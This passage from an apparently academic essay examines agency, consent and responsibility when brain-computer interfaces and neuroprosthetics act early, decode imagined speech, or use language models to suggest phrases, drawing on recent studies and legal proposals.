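*Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records electrical activity in a forearm muscle and stimulates the same muscle as soon as it detects a contraction beginning, so it doesn't have to predict the decision. Stimulating the muscle this late can still save time because a muscle becomes electrically active tens of milliseconds before it moves anything, and because current makes it contract faster than the brain's command does. The circuit adds less than a third of a millisecond of delay.

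Twelve people pressed a sensor with two fingers when a green light came on. They took 199 milliseconds on average unaided and 175 with the device, a gain of about 23 milliseconds when calculated from the unrounded averages. That is much less than the 80-millisecond gain Kasahara and colleagues reported, but the device does not need to predict whether the person will move.

Tanaka and colleagues then added the simplest kind of choice. On half the trials the light was red, and participants had to hold still. They compared their device with fixed-time stimulation, which came about 179 milliseconds after the light, whatever its colour. They chose this timing so that both systems would speed people up by a similar amount.

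| | Stimulation triggered by the muscle | Stimulation at a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Felt agency when the light was green (1–7) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Felt agency when the light was red (1–7) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Trials with the correct response | 89.2% | 50.4% |
| Average reaction time to green | 242 ms | 232 ms |

The 50.4% accuracy is expected from a device that always makes people press, because the light was green only half the time. Participants in Kasahara and colleagues' first design never had a reason to refuse, so that design could not show whether the stimulation would override a refusal. When participants had a reason to refuse, the same kind of stimulation overrode them almost every time.

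The fixed-time system also weakened people's sense of agency over presses they wanted to make. On green trials, it moved them as they intended, only slightly ahead of them, yet they rated their agency at just 3.5. Six said they sometimes could not tell who had started the movement. Three lost interest in the task, including one who said, "I just stopped paying attention."

The muscle-triggered device does not usually act early in this report's sense, because a person has normally settled on moving by the time the muscle is active. Its users' feeling of control was therefore largely accurate, but about one trial in nine went wrong, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to false activations. The device could also remove a person's last chance to stop. In the duel over a button, people sometimes tensed the calf muscle but did not press, and a muscle-triggered device would presumably have completed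 many of those presses. The device also cannot help someone like Smith with the movements she has lost.

### When an intention seems to happen

If ratings are unreliable, researchers could instead ask people when they decided and compare the answer with when the machine started, but Noel and colleagues found a difficulty with this method in their study of the paralysed man with electrodes in his motor cortex. A decoder and muscle stimulation connected his brain to his hand, so they could remove one link at a time. On some trials they closed his hand when he had not intended it. On others he intended to close it, but they switched the stimulation off.

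The participant judged that a movement happened 171 milliseconds later, relative to its true time, when he had not intended it than when he had. When he intended a movement but his hand did not move, he judged that the intention came about 200 milliseconds earlier than when his hand did move. An intention and a movement seemed closer together in time to him when both occurred.

So his report of when he had formed an intention depended partly on what happened afterwards, and could not serve as an independent check on the machine. Noel and colleagues did not start any movement before the man intended it, so they don't know how much an arm that moved early would distort such reports. But if the woman says she decided just before the arm moved, the movement may have influenced her answer.

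The recordings also time the intention only roughly. On average, the neurons' activity began to rise 14 milliseconds after the moment the man gave for his intention to move, give or take about 120 milliseconds. In 8 of the 66 neurons examined on the first day, the amount of activity before the movement varied with the time he reported. The decoder's output already differed between intended and unintended movements 1.1 seconds before the hand closed. An engineer who used that earlier signal would gain time, but the man might not yet have been able to say that he intended anything.

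This experiment measured perceived timing, not how strongly the man felt that he had made the movement, which he had rated in an earlier experiment. According to *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, activity in his motor cortex after a movement reflected whether the feedback matched his intention, and varied with his ratings. That fits the comparator model, in which the feeling depends on how well the result matches the intention rather than on which came first.

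### Setting the limit by feel

Some designers would nevertheless use the feeling of control to decide how early a machine may act. Kasahara and colleagues apply their curve to Wired Muscle, a system that helps a person catch a falling pen. A sensor on the arm of the person dropping the pen triggers stimulation in the catcher's arm. They predict an agency score of 0.18 for the original system, which gains 190 milliseconds. If the system waited until the gain was only 50 milliseconds, the catcher could still grab the pen and the score would rise to 0.65.

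The catcher's sense of agency would more than triple, but she would have no more control over whether her hand closed. In both versions the stimulation depends on the other person's muscle, so her hand would close even if she decided to let the pen fall.

Agency-Safe HMIs' *Ethical Boundaries in Ultra-Fast Neurotechnology* proposes a general rule for human-machine interfaces. Researchers would detect a person's early intention to press a key, play a sound at various times before the press, and ask how strongly the person felt they had caused the sound. The earliest timing that preserved this feeling would become the limit on how early the device may act. If the device acted any earlier, responsibility would also shift towards the system. The project has proposed these experiments but has not reported results.

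There is a reasonable argument for a limit based on the feeling of control. People can rarely call off a movement in the last 200 milliseconds or so before the muscle becomes active, so a device that steps in then speeds up a movement that was going to happen anyway and takes away little chance to stop it. The limit might keep devices within that period.

But the feeling of control does not mark where the period begins. In Kasahara and colleagues' first study, the feeling had nearly disappeared at a gain of 160 milliseconds, when it was probably already too late to stop many of the taps. More seriously, the argument applies only when a movement is already on its way. When Tanaka and colleagues' participants saw a red light, they were trying not to move, so there was no movement to speed up. Fixed-time stimulation overrode that intention, although its timing was close to what worked well when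 everyone wanted to tap. Limiting how early a system acts therefore cannot protect people from actions they do not want at all.

The limit would also vary between people. In *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, a small 2025 study, slower players rated their agency at 3.3 when the stimulation followed an average timing and 4.3 when it followed their own. For faster players, the average timing worked slightly better. The limit may also shift with practice. Agency-Safe HMIs plans to test whether people who repeatedly experience an outcome before their action start to perceive the action as coming first. If they do, a device could pass the test at ever earlier timings because its users had adapted, without giving them any more control.

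A device could also raise the ratings by producing results that people like or expect. David, Skoruppa and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, had people tap a finger and hear a sound while watching a virtual copy of their hand. Disturbing the sound's timing reduced the sense of agency more than disturbing the virtual hand's movement. If this holds for robotic arms, the woman's sense of agency will depend much more on whether the coffee arrives as she expects than on how the reach began.

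A strong feeling of agency does not prove that a person was in control. People claimed taps as their own when a machine had started them, most readily when the machine did roughly what they were about to do. An arm that predicts its user well will produce many such cases, and in those cases nobody finds out what the arm would have done if the user had wanted something else.

A better test could build on Tanaka and colleagues' red light. Researchers could ask the woman to decide against the coffee on some trials, or to change her mind after the arm has started, and count how often the arm does what she wants. They would still need a way to study the mornings when she has not decided, because telling her to refuse gives her a decision. The rule in Agency-Safe HMIs includes a more promising alternative, which lets a device start early if it has a confirmation step or a hold-to-continue signal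 and so gives her control directly, however the movement feels.

Ratings are still worth collecting because a low one is a useful warning. When the fixed-time system kept overriding people, some of them gave up trying to control their own fingers. If the woman similarly stopped paying attention to her arm, she would take longer to notice a reach she needed to stop.

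## What counts as permission: commands, passwords and standing consent

The woman could tell her arm in the morning to reach whenever it predicts that she wants coffee. She would then have permitted an early reach without having decided on that particular one. How much this permission is worth depends on what she knew when she gave it. An authorisation is an act by which a person permits a device to do something, and it can take four forms:

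| Form | Example | What she knows when she gives it | What a wrong prediction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for each act | Trying to press a key | Which act she wants, and that she wants it now | Usually one small error that she can see |
| A choice among suggestions | Picking a phrase from a screen | The options, but not what the list left out | A whole wrong phrase, which may sound right to everyone else |
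| A switch that opens a period of use | Imagining a password | That the device is on, and roughly what she will use it for | Unwanted output until she closes the period |
| Standing consent to a class of actions | Letting the arm fetch coffee whenever it predicts she wants some | The kind of action and perhaps how often it goes wrong, but not the occasion | An action she may not be expecting, which can recur until she withdraws consent |

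Requiring a command for each act leaves the least to prediction. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant whose users type on an ordinary keyboard layout by trying to move their fingers. They can reach about 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

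A person gives such a command as she decides to act, so it cannot authorise a device to act before she decides. A choice from a menu cannot either, because the device waits for it. Only an open switch or standing consent can permit an action she has not yet decided on, and with these she knows least about what will happen.

Suppose the arm makes 20 reaches a day and one in 20 is unwanted. If the woman knows this and gives standing consent, she accepts about one unwanted reach a day. Accepting that risk is different from agreeing to a particular unwanted reach, such as one that knocks over her coffee.

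### When silence counts as permission

If a waiter is already pouring when he asks a guest whether she wants more wine, he cannot take her silence as a yes. Silence can express permission only if the person knows that an objection would be heeded, has time to make one, and can make it without much trouble.

If a user doesn't have enough time to veto an action, she will be silent whether or not she wants it, so her silence is no evidence that she does.

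A user may have agreed in advance to a device that acts unless she stops it. That agreement can count as permission, but her later silence adds nothing to it. An engineer who relies on the agreement would need to show that she knew which actions she would be unable to stop. The same question arises with orders given to weapons in advance, where far more is at stake.

Objecting also has to be easy enough. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026) describes 22 months of home use of a speech and cursor implant by T15, a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. According to a summary of the paper, changes to the correction screen raised the share of sentences marked fully correct from about 40% to 59%, while correction time rose from 19 seconds per trial to between 34 and 62 seconds. T15 was evidently willing to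 take that time, but a tired user might let a wrong sentence stand, and a listener should be slow to treat that as approval.

### Why speech is harder to authorise than a reach

In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) analyse implants that would turn words a person vividly imagines saying into synthetic speech. They distinguish control over whether anything is spoken from control over what is spoken and how. Someone using a robotic arm can usually choose the goal in advance, such as picking up a cup, and may not care which path the hand takes. Speakers, however, often start with only a "hazy intention". A person may know that she wants to disagree but find the words as she speaks, so she has no finished sentence to approve beforehand.

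Phones also guess words, but Maslen and Rainey argue that predictive texting leaves the writer with much more control. She sees each guess and can reject it, and nobody else reads the message until she presses send. Pressing send is an extra "go" command, and the draft gives her something definite to approve. Continuous synthetic speech has no draft, so the speaker hears the words when everyone else does. This may make it harder for her to tell what she meant from what the device supplied.

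Adding a send button would slow T15 down. He communicates at up to 60 words a minute, or one word a second. If each word also needed a command that took half a second, his speed would fall to 40 words a minute. Approving ten words at a time would add only 5% to the time, but his listener would wait ten seconds in silence for each batch. Newer systems leave even less time for approval. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports a delay of 10 milliseconds between brain signal and voice, which is too short for anyone to check a word.

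People who speak without a device do not check each word either. Physically trying to say a word is a command, so a device that responds only to attempts gets a command for every word. The lack of a separate go command is more serious for a device driven by imagined speech, because people imagine words for many reasons besides wanting to say them. It is also serious for words the software adds.

Maslen and Rainey recommend that developers either build in a go command that starts speech or find a reliable way to distinguish what the user intends to say aloud from her inner monologue. They also want a separate veto that stops speech partway through. The veto would limit the damage but not always prevent it. For example, a user who stops her device after "I never liked" withholds the name, but her listeners may guess it.

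*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes two controls of this kind. The user can start and stop the decoder, and can read the decoded text before accepting it. The second control lets the user review the text as a draft if the conversation can wait.

Better decoding would not remove the need for permission. Maslen and Rainey point out that a device could reproduce an intrusive thought word for word, and the user might still not identify with what it said. An accurate decoder is also worse for privacy than a poor one, because it reveals more of what the user meant to keep private.

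### Imagined speech and the password

Most speech implants require users to try to speak, which is tiring when the muscles barely work. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether imagining the words would be enough. The four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS, including T15 and a man who could move only his eyes, and the fourth had had a stroke.

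Imagined words produced a similar but weaker pattern of brain activity to attempted words. Three participants used a decoder that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two of the participants tried, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%. All three preferred imagining speech to attempting it, partly because it took less effort.

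In tests on recorded data, a decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded imagined sentences better than chance. An implant built for attempted speech could therefore voice something its user had only thought.

Kunz and colleagues then looked for words that nobody had asked the participants to imagine. One woman memorised a row of three arrows and moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode each arrow's direction better than chance from activity in a speech area of her motor cortex. They could not do this when she memorised a line drawing that called for similar movements. She had probably remembered the arrows by repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself.

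Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a crowded grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. In the other, the same two people thought about verbal prompts such as a favourite film quote, and the decoder produced an average of 22 words for one person and 9 for the other. Most of the output was gibberish, and Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. But the decoder still produced about five words per trial when participants were told to "clear your mind". Without some kind of switch, a device like this could speak for someone trying to think of nothing.

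Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards, one of them for devices driven by attempted speech. They trained a decoder on both attempted and imagined sentences and labelled the imagined ones as silence. On recorded data, this effectively prevented output during imagined speech and largely preserved the decoding of attempted speech, but nobody had yet tried it live. The decoder can learn the difference because trying to speak changes brain activity in a way that does not depend on the word. This "motor-intent" signal was present even in the man who could move only his eyes, so a person may be able to give a command for each word without moving at all.

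That method cannot protect someone whose device is supposed to decode imagined speech, so the researchers used a password. One participant, a woman with ALS, had to imagine "chittychittybangbang" before any sentence she wanted the system to output. She imagined each of 40 sentences twice, once with the password and once without. In 79 of the 80 trials, the system responded correctly, producing text after the password and nothing without it.

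The system almost always detected whether she wanted to say something, but it was much less reliable at decoding what she wanted to say. In the sentences that followed a password, the word error rate was 43% with a vocabulary of only 50 words, so the password permitted an output without ensuring that it was correct.

Eighty trials also give limited information about daily life. Even if none of the 40 sentences without a password had unlocked the system, the true false-unlock rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%. At a rate of only 1%, someone who silently thinks 1,000 sentences a day would unlock it by accident about ten times daily. The researchers had set the language software to treat the password as equally likely to be present or absent, which matched the test. An engineer could set it to treat the password as less likely, but the system would then miss more real passwords.

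The password in this test covered one sentence. If it unlocked the system for an hour of conversation, the user would have to lock the system again whenever she wanted to think in private, and people usually can't predict when they will have a private thought. A shorter period is safer but requires her to give the password more often.

Devices that keep learning also complicate both open periods and standing consent. T15's decoder kept retraining on his sentences while he used it, even during the evaluation. A person who consents to such a device in January may be using a rather different one by June. Retraining will often improve it, but its mistakes may no longer be the ones she agreed to risk. She should be told when they change, and asked for consent again if they become more serious.

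### How much of a sentence comes from the user

Speech decoders usually combine brain signals with a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to occur together. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech brain-computer interfaces, warns that fluent output may come partly from the language model rather than the brain signals.

Suppose a woman means to say "I feel old". Her brain signals favour "old" over "cold" by 3 to 1, but the language model rates "cold" as six times as likely after "I feel". Multiplying the two gives

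odds of "cold" against "old" = 1/3 × 6 = 2

so the device says that she feels cold. Her listener hears a sensible sentence and fetches a blanket.

The same calculation can measure how much each source contributed. Counting each doubling of the odds as one bit of evidence, her signals supplied 1.6 bits in favour of "old" and the model supplied 2.6 bits in favour of "cold". Researchers could record both figures for every word and report how often the model overrode the signals. They could also rerun the recording with the language model switched off and count how many words changed. Both methods would miss errors that the signals and the model shared.

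In the counting experiment, the language model's contribution was unusually clear. Kunz and colleagues used a model that could produce only the numbers from one to twenty, so it would produce numbers whatever the participants were thinking. Only the order of the numbers could be evidence of the participants' thoughts. When the researchers ran imagined sentences through the same software, it again produced numbers, but they did not increase.

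A low error rate doesn't show whether a decoder did well because the brain signals were clear or because people in the test said predictable things. A decoder that relied on predictable speech would do worst when its user said something unexpected, and the language model would make the mistake harder to spot.

### Choosing a phrase that an AI wrote

Spelling systems that use EEG are slow, so several groups have added language models that suggest words or phrases. *ChatBCI* (2024) suggested words to seven people, who each copied a sentence they had composed themselves and improvised another from the suggestions. *MindChat* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended the suggestions to whole sentences.

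ChatBCI-Assist, which Rutgers University announced in November 2026, is designed around the needs of people with ALS. Łysoń (2026), in *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI*, describes how it works. The user looks at a screen of letters, words and phrases whose rows and columns flash. Like other reactive BCIs, the system identifies the item she wants from her brain's response to the flashes. The number of flashes it requires varies. The language model bases its suggestions on her earlier choices and the conversation so far.

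张 (2026), in *无需逐字拼写*, gives the example of someone who wants to say "I want water" and can pick a suggested phrase meaning "please pour me a glass of water" or spell the message herself. The model runs on a local computer, so her private messages don't have to go over the internet.

Ten healthy people tested the system. They averaged 19.7 characters a minute when they had to reproduce sentences exactly, nearly twice the speed of conventional dictionary predictions, and 30.7 when they only had to preserve the meaning, nearly three times the conventional speed. They also found the system less tiring. The Rutgers team is still planning trials with people who have ALS.

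Łysoń points out that the higher figure does not mean the system reads the brain three times as fast, because the AI may write most of the message. Measuring speed in characters also gives wordier messages a higher score. At the average rates, the 31 characters of "please pour me a glass of water" would take about 61 seconds in the meaning-only mode, while the 12 characters of "I want water" would take 37 seconds to spell exactly. Times for individual phrases will differ, and a good suggestion might need only one selection. Messages per minute would better measure what the user gains.

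The number of characters she types is an equally poor measure of her share of the message. If she enters "w" and "a" and then picks the polite request, she has typed 2 of its 31 characters, or about 6%. But if the screen offers eight phrases, she alone decides which one to send, though she has very little control over which phrases it offers.

She permitted the device to output the phrase by picking it, provided that she read it and could have refused. It is less clear that she authorised the wording, because she may have picked the closest phrase on offer. The meaning-only test cannot show whether she did, since it counts any wording with the right meaning as a success. The improvisation task in *ChatBCI* has a related limitation, because a person who starts without a fixed sentence has nothing to compare the result with. Whether the suggestions also changed what people wanted to say is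 a separate question.

According to Maslen and Rainey, a synthetic sentence belongs to its user if, on reflection and knowing that the device influenced it, she would endorse it as fitting her values, desires and beliefs, or could give other reasons for endorsing it. She need not have composed it. A device that has learned her habitual phrases might say what she was about to say, as friends sometimes do. Maslen and Rainey treat responsibility separately. A user who knew the risks might be to blame for letting her device produce a hurtful sentence, but not for its particular content.

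This account of ownership is plausible, but it cannot replace permission. Suppose a man ends every call to his brother with "love you". One evening, after a quarrel, he decides to leave it out, but his device adds it because he usually says it. The words fit his character and he may well still mean them, so by this test they are probably his, even though he had decided not to say them.

Wording matters less when the purpose of a message is practical. Someone who is thirsty can reasonably accept the suggested phrase "please pour me a glass of water" to save effort. But the recipient of an apology may care whether the speaker came up with the words herself. *From Neurons to Conversation* recommends describing systems that paraphrase or predict as "co-expression", making clear where the words came from, and letting users opt out. A screen could mark which phrases the user picked and which words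 she spelled, although some users would reasonably prefer not to show every listener how they wrote a message.

A selection error is also more serious when the options are whole phrases. The wrong letter in "watrr" is easy to see and usually harmless. If the system misreads her choice and outputs "I'm not thirsty", the sentence looks as deliberate as the one she wanted. A confirmation step would catch many of these errors, and she would still communicate faster than by spelling everything.

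How much control over her wording she should have to give up for speed also depends on the technology available to her. The implant's users command each keystroke and reach twenty-two words a minute. That is roughly 110 characters a minute, more than three times the rate of ChatBCI-Assist in its faster mode. People who cannot have surgery, or do not want it, face a harder choice between speed and control over their wording.

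A user could accept the model's phrases for requests and small talk but spell out anything with serious consequences. If a patient's screen reads "I want to stop treatment", her doctor should ask her to confirm it in her own words. Spelling "stop treatment" would take about 43 seconds at the speed the healthy participants reached, and probably longer for her, but a decision this serious justifies the delay.

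## Whose action it is when the device goes first

A man with a brain-controlled prosthetic arm is quarrelling with his brother on a station platform. A bystander tells him to calm down, and he feels an urge to hit her. He has always suppressed such urges before. This time the arm's decoder detects that his brain is preparing a punch, and the arm swings at once. The fist lands 300 milliseconds later, before he has decided whether to hit her and too soon for him to stop it.

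The bystander will probably say that the user hit her, and the user will probably say that the arm did. Who is right depends on what makes a movement somebody's action.

### The causal theory of action

The standard philosophical answer is the causal theory of action. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) applies it to BCIs. Under this theory, an event is a person's action if her mental states, such as intentions and beliefs, gave her a reason for it and caused it in the right way. The theory does not require muscle movement, so the movement of a robotic arm can be an action. If a paralysed woman imagines a movement to select a word on a screen, and the BCI selects it, she has performed an action.

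The words "in the right way" exclude certain accidents. In a well-known example, Bob intends to shoot the sheriff, but the thought makes him so nervous that his finger cramps and pulls the trigger. His intention caused the shot, but he lost control before he could carry it out. He is like the man whose legs gave way just as he meant to kneel and propose.

Bob had an intention, but a device that acts early can start a movement when the person has only the brain activity that sometimes leads to an intention. The man on the platform had an urge, and his brain had begun to prepare a punch. He never intended to throw it, so on the causal theory the blow was not his action.

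The woman with the coffee is a harder case, because she did decide to reach, 300 milliseconds after the arm started. Her decision came too late to cause the start of the reach, so it cannot make the start her action. It could make the rest of the reach hers if the arm checked for her decision and would have stopped without it. If the arm fixed its target at the start and never checked again, her decision made no difference to the reach.

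One could instead argue that the early reach is the woman's action by appealing to her plan. Steinert and colleagues consider someone who drives from Paris to Rome, changing gear and braking without thinking about it. Denying that the drive is the driver's action would be strange, since he set out to make it and the small movements all serve that purpose. If the woman got up intending to have coffee and relies on her arm to fetch it, the early reach might count as her action for a similar reason. The argument is weaker if she was only partly inclined to drink, and it fails for the punch, because the man had no plan to hit anyone.

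### Starting, steering and stopping

Critics of the causal theory object that it considers only what came before a movement, not what the person can do during it. Steinert and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of control. Executory control is giving the command that starts a movement, guidance control is adjusting it along the way, and veto control is stopping it. They suggest that a movement can be a person's action only if she has executory or guidance control, so veto control alone is not enough. People often move their hands in conversation without noticing and could stop if they noticed, but Steinert and colleagues doubt that this ability makes the movements actions.

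The man on the platform had none of the three. More surprisingly, this view also implies that the woman's early reach is not her action if all she could do was stop it. At most, she let it happen. This seems right to me. Similarly, a passenger who stays on a bus past her stop is responsible for staying on, although she did not drive the bus.

Steinert and colleagues also argue that active BCIs can make actions more deliberate than ordinary ones, because only conscious mental effort, not unconscious preparation, can trigger the device. That depends on the decoder, since the one Nancy Smith used to play the piano may have been responding to her preparation for the next note. Steinert and colleagues expect some future devices to predict what their users want, and they find it somewhat paradoxical that such devices may work best by removing the user's role in starting the movement.

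### When imagining an act triggers it

Noland Arbaugh's decoder might play a chess move he was only considering. Mehta calls this kind of risk the contemplation conundrum and argues that such a move would be voluntary but unintentional. When he plays, Arbaugh intends both to imagine a move and to make a move on the board. If the decoder picks up a move he was weighing, he has willingly imagined it and he did want to play, but he did not mean to play that move. Similarly, someone who intentionally flips a switch to turn on the light may unintentionally start the heating instead.

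Engineers could try raising the decoder's threshold, assuming that people imagine the move they have chosen more vividly than the moves they reject. Mehta replies that vividness varies greatly between people, and that nobody has found a brain signal that distinguishes considering a movement from intending it. Testing people with aphantasia, who cannot voluntarily form mental images, would be useful because their signals could not depend on a vivid picture. The motor-intent signal in Kunz and colleagues' speech experiments is more encouraging, but it helps only if the user works the device by attempting movements, so it would not distinguish between two imagined chess moves.

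Suppose the man on the platform pictured the punch on purpose because doing so relieved his anger. The imagining was then voluntary, but not necessarily the blow. Arbaugh wanted to move some piece or other, whereas the man did not want his arm to do anything. Mehta's argument requires an intention to act as well as an intention to imagine, so it does not apply to the blow. If the image came to him unbidden, even the imagining was involuntary.

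### Blame for using an unreliable device

In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) argue that people should generally treat actions performed through a brain-computer interface like ordinary ones, but that limited control and foresight can change how much blame a user deserves. They describe a man who controls a robotic arm by vividly imagining movements. During an argument, he punches someone with it, then says he did not mean to. Hardly anyone would believe him if he had used a natural arm. With the robotic arm it could well be true, since he may have imagined the punch involuntarily or the decoder may have misread him. Rainey and colleagues also recognise that a device could start before its user decides to act.

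Poor control seems to reduce a user's blame for each accident. But if he knows his control is poor, using the device at all can look reckless. Rainey and colleagues partly resolve this by asking whether he needs the device. Someone who depends on a BCI wheelchair deserves more leeway if the wheelchair hits a pedestrian than someone who drives one for fun. They compare this leeway to the "reasonable adjustments" that UK employers must make for disabled staff.

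Needing the device does not excuse carelessness, however. Rainey and colleagues would hold the wheelchair user responsible if she failed to consider the chance of hitting someone. If the man's arm had already lashed out in two quarrels and he went into a third without switching it off, he would deserve blame for that, even though he did not choose the blow.

Separating these two things also helps with a problem of luck. A second man on the platform might have the same urge but a natural arm, suppress the urge, and go home. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the worry that BCI users may deserve more blame and punishment because of factors beyond their control, which applies to pairs like this. If we blame the first man only for how he chose and used his arm, he is not worse off merely for having had the urge.

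### Reflexes and habits

One might object that people often move before they reflect. A goalkeeper dives before she has thought about it, and an experienced driver brakes out of habit. If these can count as their own actions, it may seem unfair to treat a punch that a device throws after decoding someone's intent differently.

Part of the difference is that people can train and inhibit their habits. A man with a bad temper can learn to keep his hands still, usually even when he feels an urge to move them, and the duel over a button suggests that he can do so after his brain has started preparing the movement. A decoder that responds to the preparation acts before he can hold back, so his years of practice do not help him. He would have to learn not to have the urge, and Steinert and colleagues point to research suggesting that suppressing thoughts is hard.

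Training with the device might help in another way. Learning to control a prosthetic limb can take weeks, and Rainey and colleagues compare it to learning to drive. A trained driver should foresee problems that a beginner would miss, so we can criticise her for more specific mistakes. The man might learn to produce a special signal for movements he really wants, but an arm that waited for that signal would no longer act early. Engineers could also retrain the decoder to ignore his urges, but that would improve the arm without changing his self-control.

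Researchers could test how far the comparison with habits holds by keeping the decoder fixed, asking users to reduce one harmless kind of unwanted movement, and counting how often it occurred over several weeks. The movement would be somewhat like a habit if practice made it rarer, and more like a reflex if practice made no difference.

### The criminal law's act requirement

Criminal offences generally require an act or a failure to act. According to Steinert and colleagues, the US Model Penal Code, a model for state legislation, defines an act as a bodily movement. The Code classes reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and other movements that do not come from the person's effort or determination as involuntary. German legal scholars similarly define an act as a bodily movement controlled by the will.

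The first difficulty in prosecuting the man is that his arm is a machine. Steinert and colleagues think a court might treat an artificial limb as part of the body, but could not stretch "bodily movement" to cover a drone. Read literally, the law might then not apply to someone who deliberately injured a person with a brain-controlled drone. They propose expanding the definition to include "mental acts that produce an effect in the external world". Rainey and colleagues also want a broader definition. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions*, however, takes the view that the law already attributes misconduct through a BCI to its user.

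The other difficulty is that he did not will the punch. The broader definition would probably not change this, because Steinert and colleagues separate mental acts, such as deliberately imagining a movement, from thoughts that just happen to someone. An urge he did not summon would be one of those thoughts. If he had pictured the punch on purpose, knowing that the arm might respond, that could count as an act, and he could be guilty of negligence.

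That would be a considerable change, since everyone else can legally imagine punching someone. Steinert and colleagues accept that BCI users would lose some freedom of thought, and say that users need to know this. I think the loss is easier to justify for a drone flown for fun than for an arm that someone needs all day, because that person can't reasonably be expected to guard their imagination the whole time.

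A prosecutor might do better to look at what the man did before the quarrel. Steinert and colleagues note that a user could be negligent in using a BCI if he could foresee the harm, much as a driver who knows he has seizures may be negligent in driving. They also mention liability for failing to stop a movement, but that applies only if the man could have stopped it. On the figures used earlier, he had 0.3 seconds and would have needed 0.6 just to notice the swing and decide to stop it.

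### Who should pay for the injury

Even if the man committed no crime, someone may have to pay for the bystander's dental treatment. The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* covers some writers who compare a BCI user to a driver or a dog owner, and others who treat unintended movements as flaws in the device. The dog comparison is useful because an owner can be liable when the dog bites someone. The man could likewise owe compensation for a blow that was not his action.

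The review also cites a survey in which most BCI researchers held users responsible for what they do through the device. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021), an editorial in NanoEthics, reports that a German survey found strong support for the same view. The editorial adds that users themselves tend to deny responsibility, at least when an action fails or does harm. Opinions about BCI actions in general may not apply to a movement the user never started.

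In the platform case, I would put most of the responsibility on the maker, because it chose the threshold and could better foresee the result. Suppose each user has 100 violent urges a year and the arm acts on one in a thousand. A user would expect one blow every ten years and might reasonably think his arm was safe, but a maker with 5,000 users should expect 500 blows a year.

The maker could also have set different thresholds for different movements. If an unwanted punch does 1,000 times as much harm as a wanted fast movement does good, Horvitz's rule gives a threshold of about 0.999, compared with 0.91 for the open cup of coffee. Even 0.999 would allow too many blows if the decoder's probabilities were badly calibrated. A safer arm would make fast movements towards a person only after a separate go command, like the one Maslen and Rainey recommend for speech.

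Some of this responsibility could shift to the user if he lowered the threshold himself, understood the risk and had a safer setting available. A warning in the manual would shift much less, even if it helped to satisfy the tracing condition. Someone who reads that his arm may hit people when he is angry can take it off or stay at home, but neither is reasonable to ask of someone who needs the arm.

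### UNESCO's recommendation and a European proposal

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can use as a basis for their own policies. According to a UNESCO brochure, its main provisions include free and informed decisions about one's own nervous system and a ban on pressuring people to use neurotechnology. Under the Recommendation, governments should also ensure that consumer devices have simple opt-out features, and should address the ethical questions raised by closed-loop environments, in which a system responds to a person's neural signals and may influence that person in turn.

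These provisions mainly protect the choice to use a device. The man on the platform may have chosen freely to use the device but had no say in the punch. An opt-out feature would let him switch the arm off before a quarrel but would not help once it was swinging. The provision closest to his case is a principle of accountability. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that, under this principle, everyone involved in a device's life cycle should anticipate and address potential harms. That would give the maker a reason to reconsider its threshold, but it does not by itself determine how the maker and user should split the cost of an injury.

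*Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*, by Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, argues that existing European law leaves gaps. It is a position paper from ethics organisations and academics, and the Commission has not proposed the recommended rules itself. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative and subliminal techniques, but that it may be unclear whether the Act covers systems that infer a user's intentions. The prosthetic arm illustrates this gap because it acted on an urge the man already had and would have resisted, and did not manipulate him into wanting to hit anyone.

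Jotterand and colleagues recommend regulating BCIs according to their risks, covering them in a planned Biotech Act, and adding protection of the human mind to the EU's fundamental rights. They also want the law to distinguish therapeutic devices from recreational and enhancing ones, much as Rainey and colleagues distinguish users who need a BCI from those who use one for fun. A risk-based rule could require a higher threshold for an arm that can injure people than for a cursor. But they make no recommendation about who should compensate the bystander.

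## Weapons triggered by a soldier's brain response

An army might want a gun that fires before a soldier has decided to shoot, because his brain responds to a target before his finger can pull the trigger. No publicly known weapon in service fires on such a response. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025) describes military neurotechnology as at a very early stage, with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries. Armies keep some of this work secret, so the public record may be incomplete.

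### What armies and companies have built

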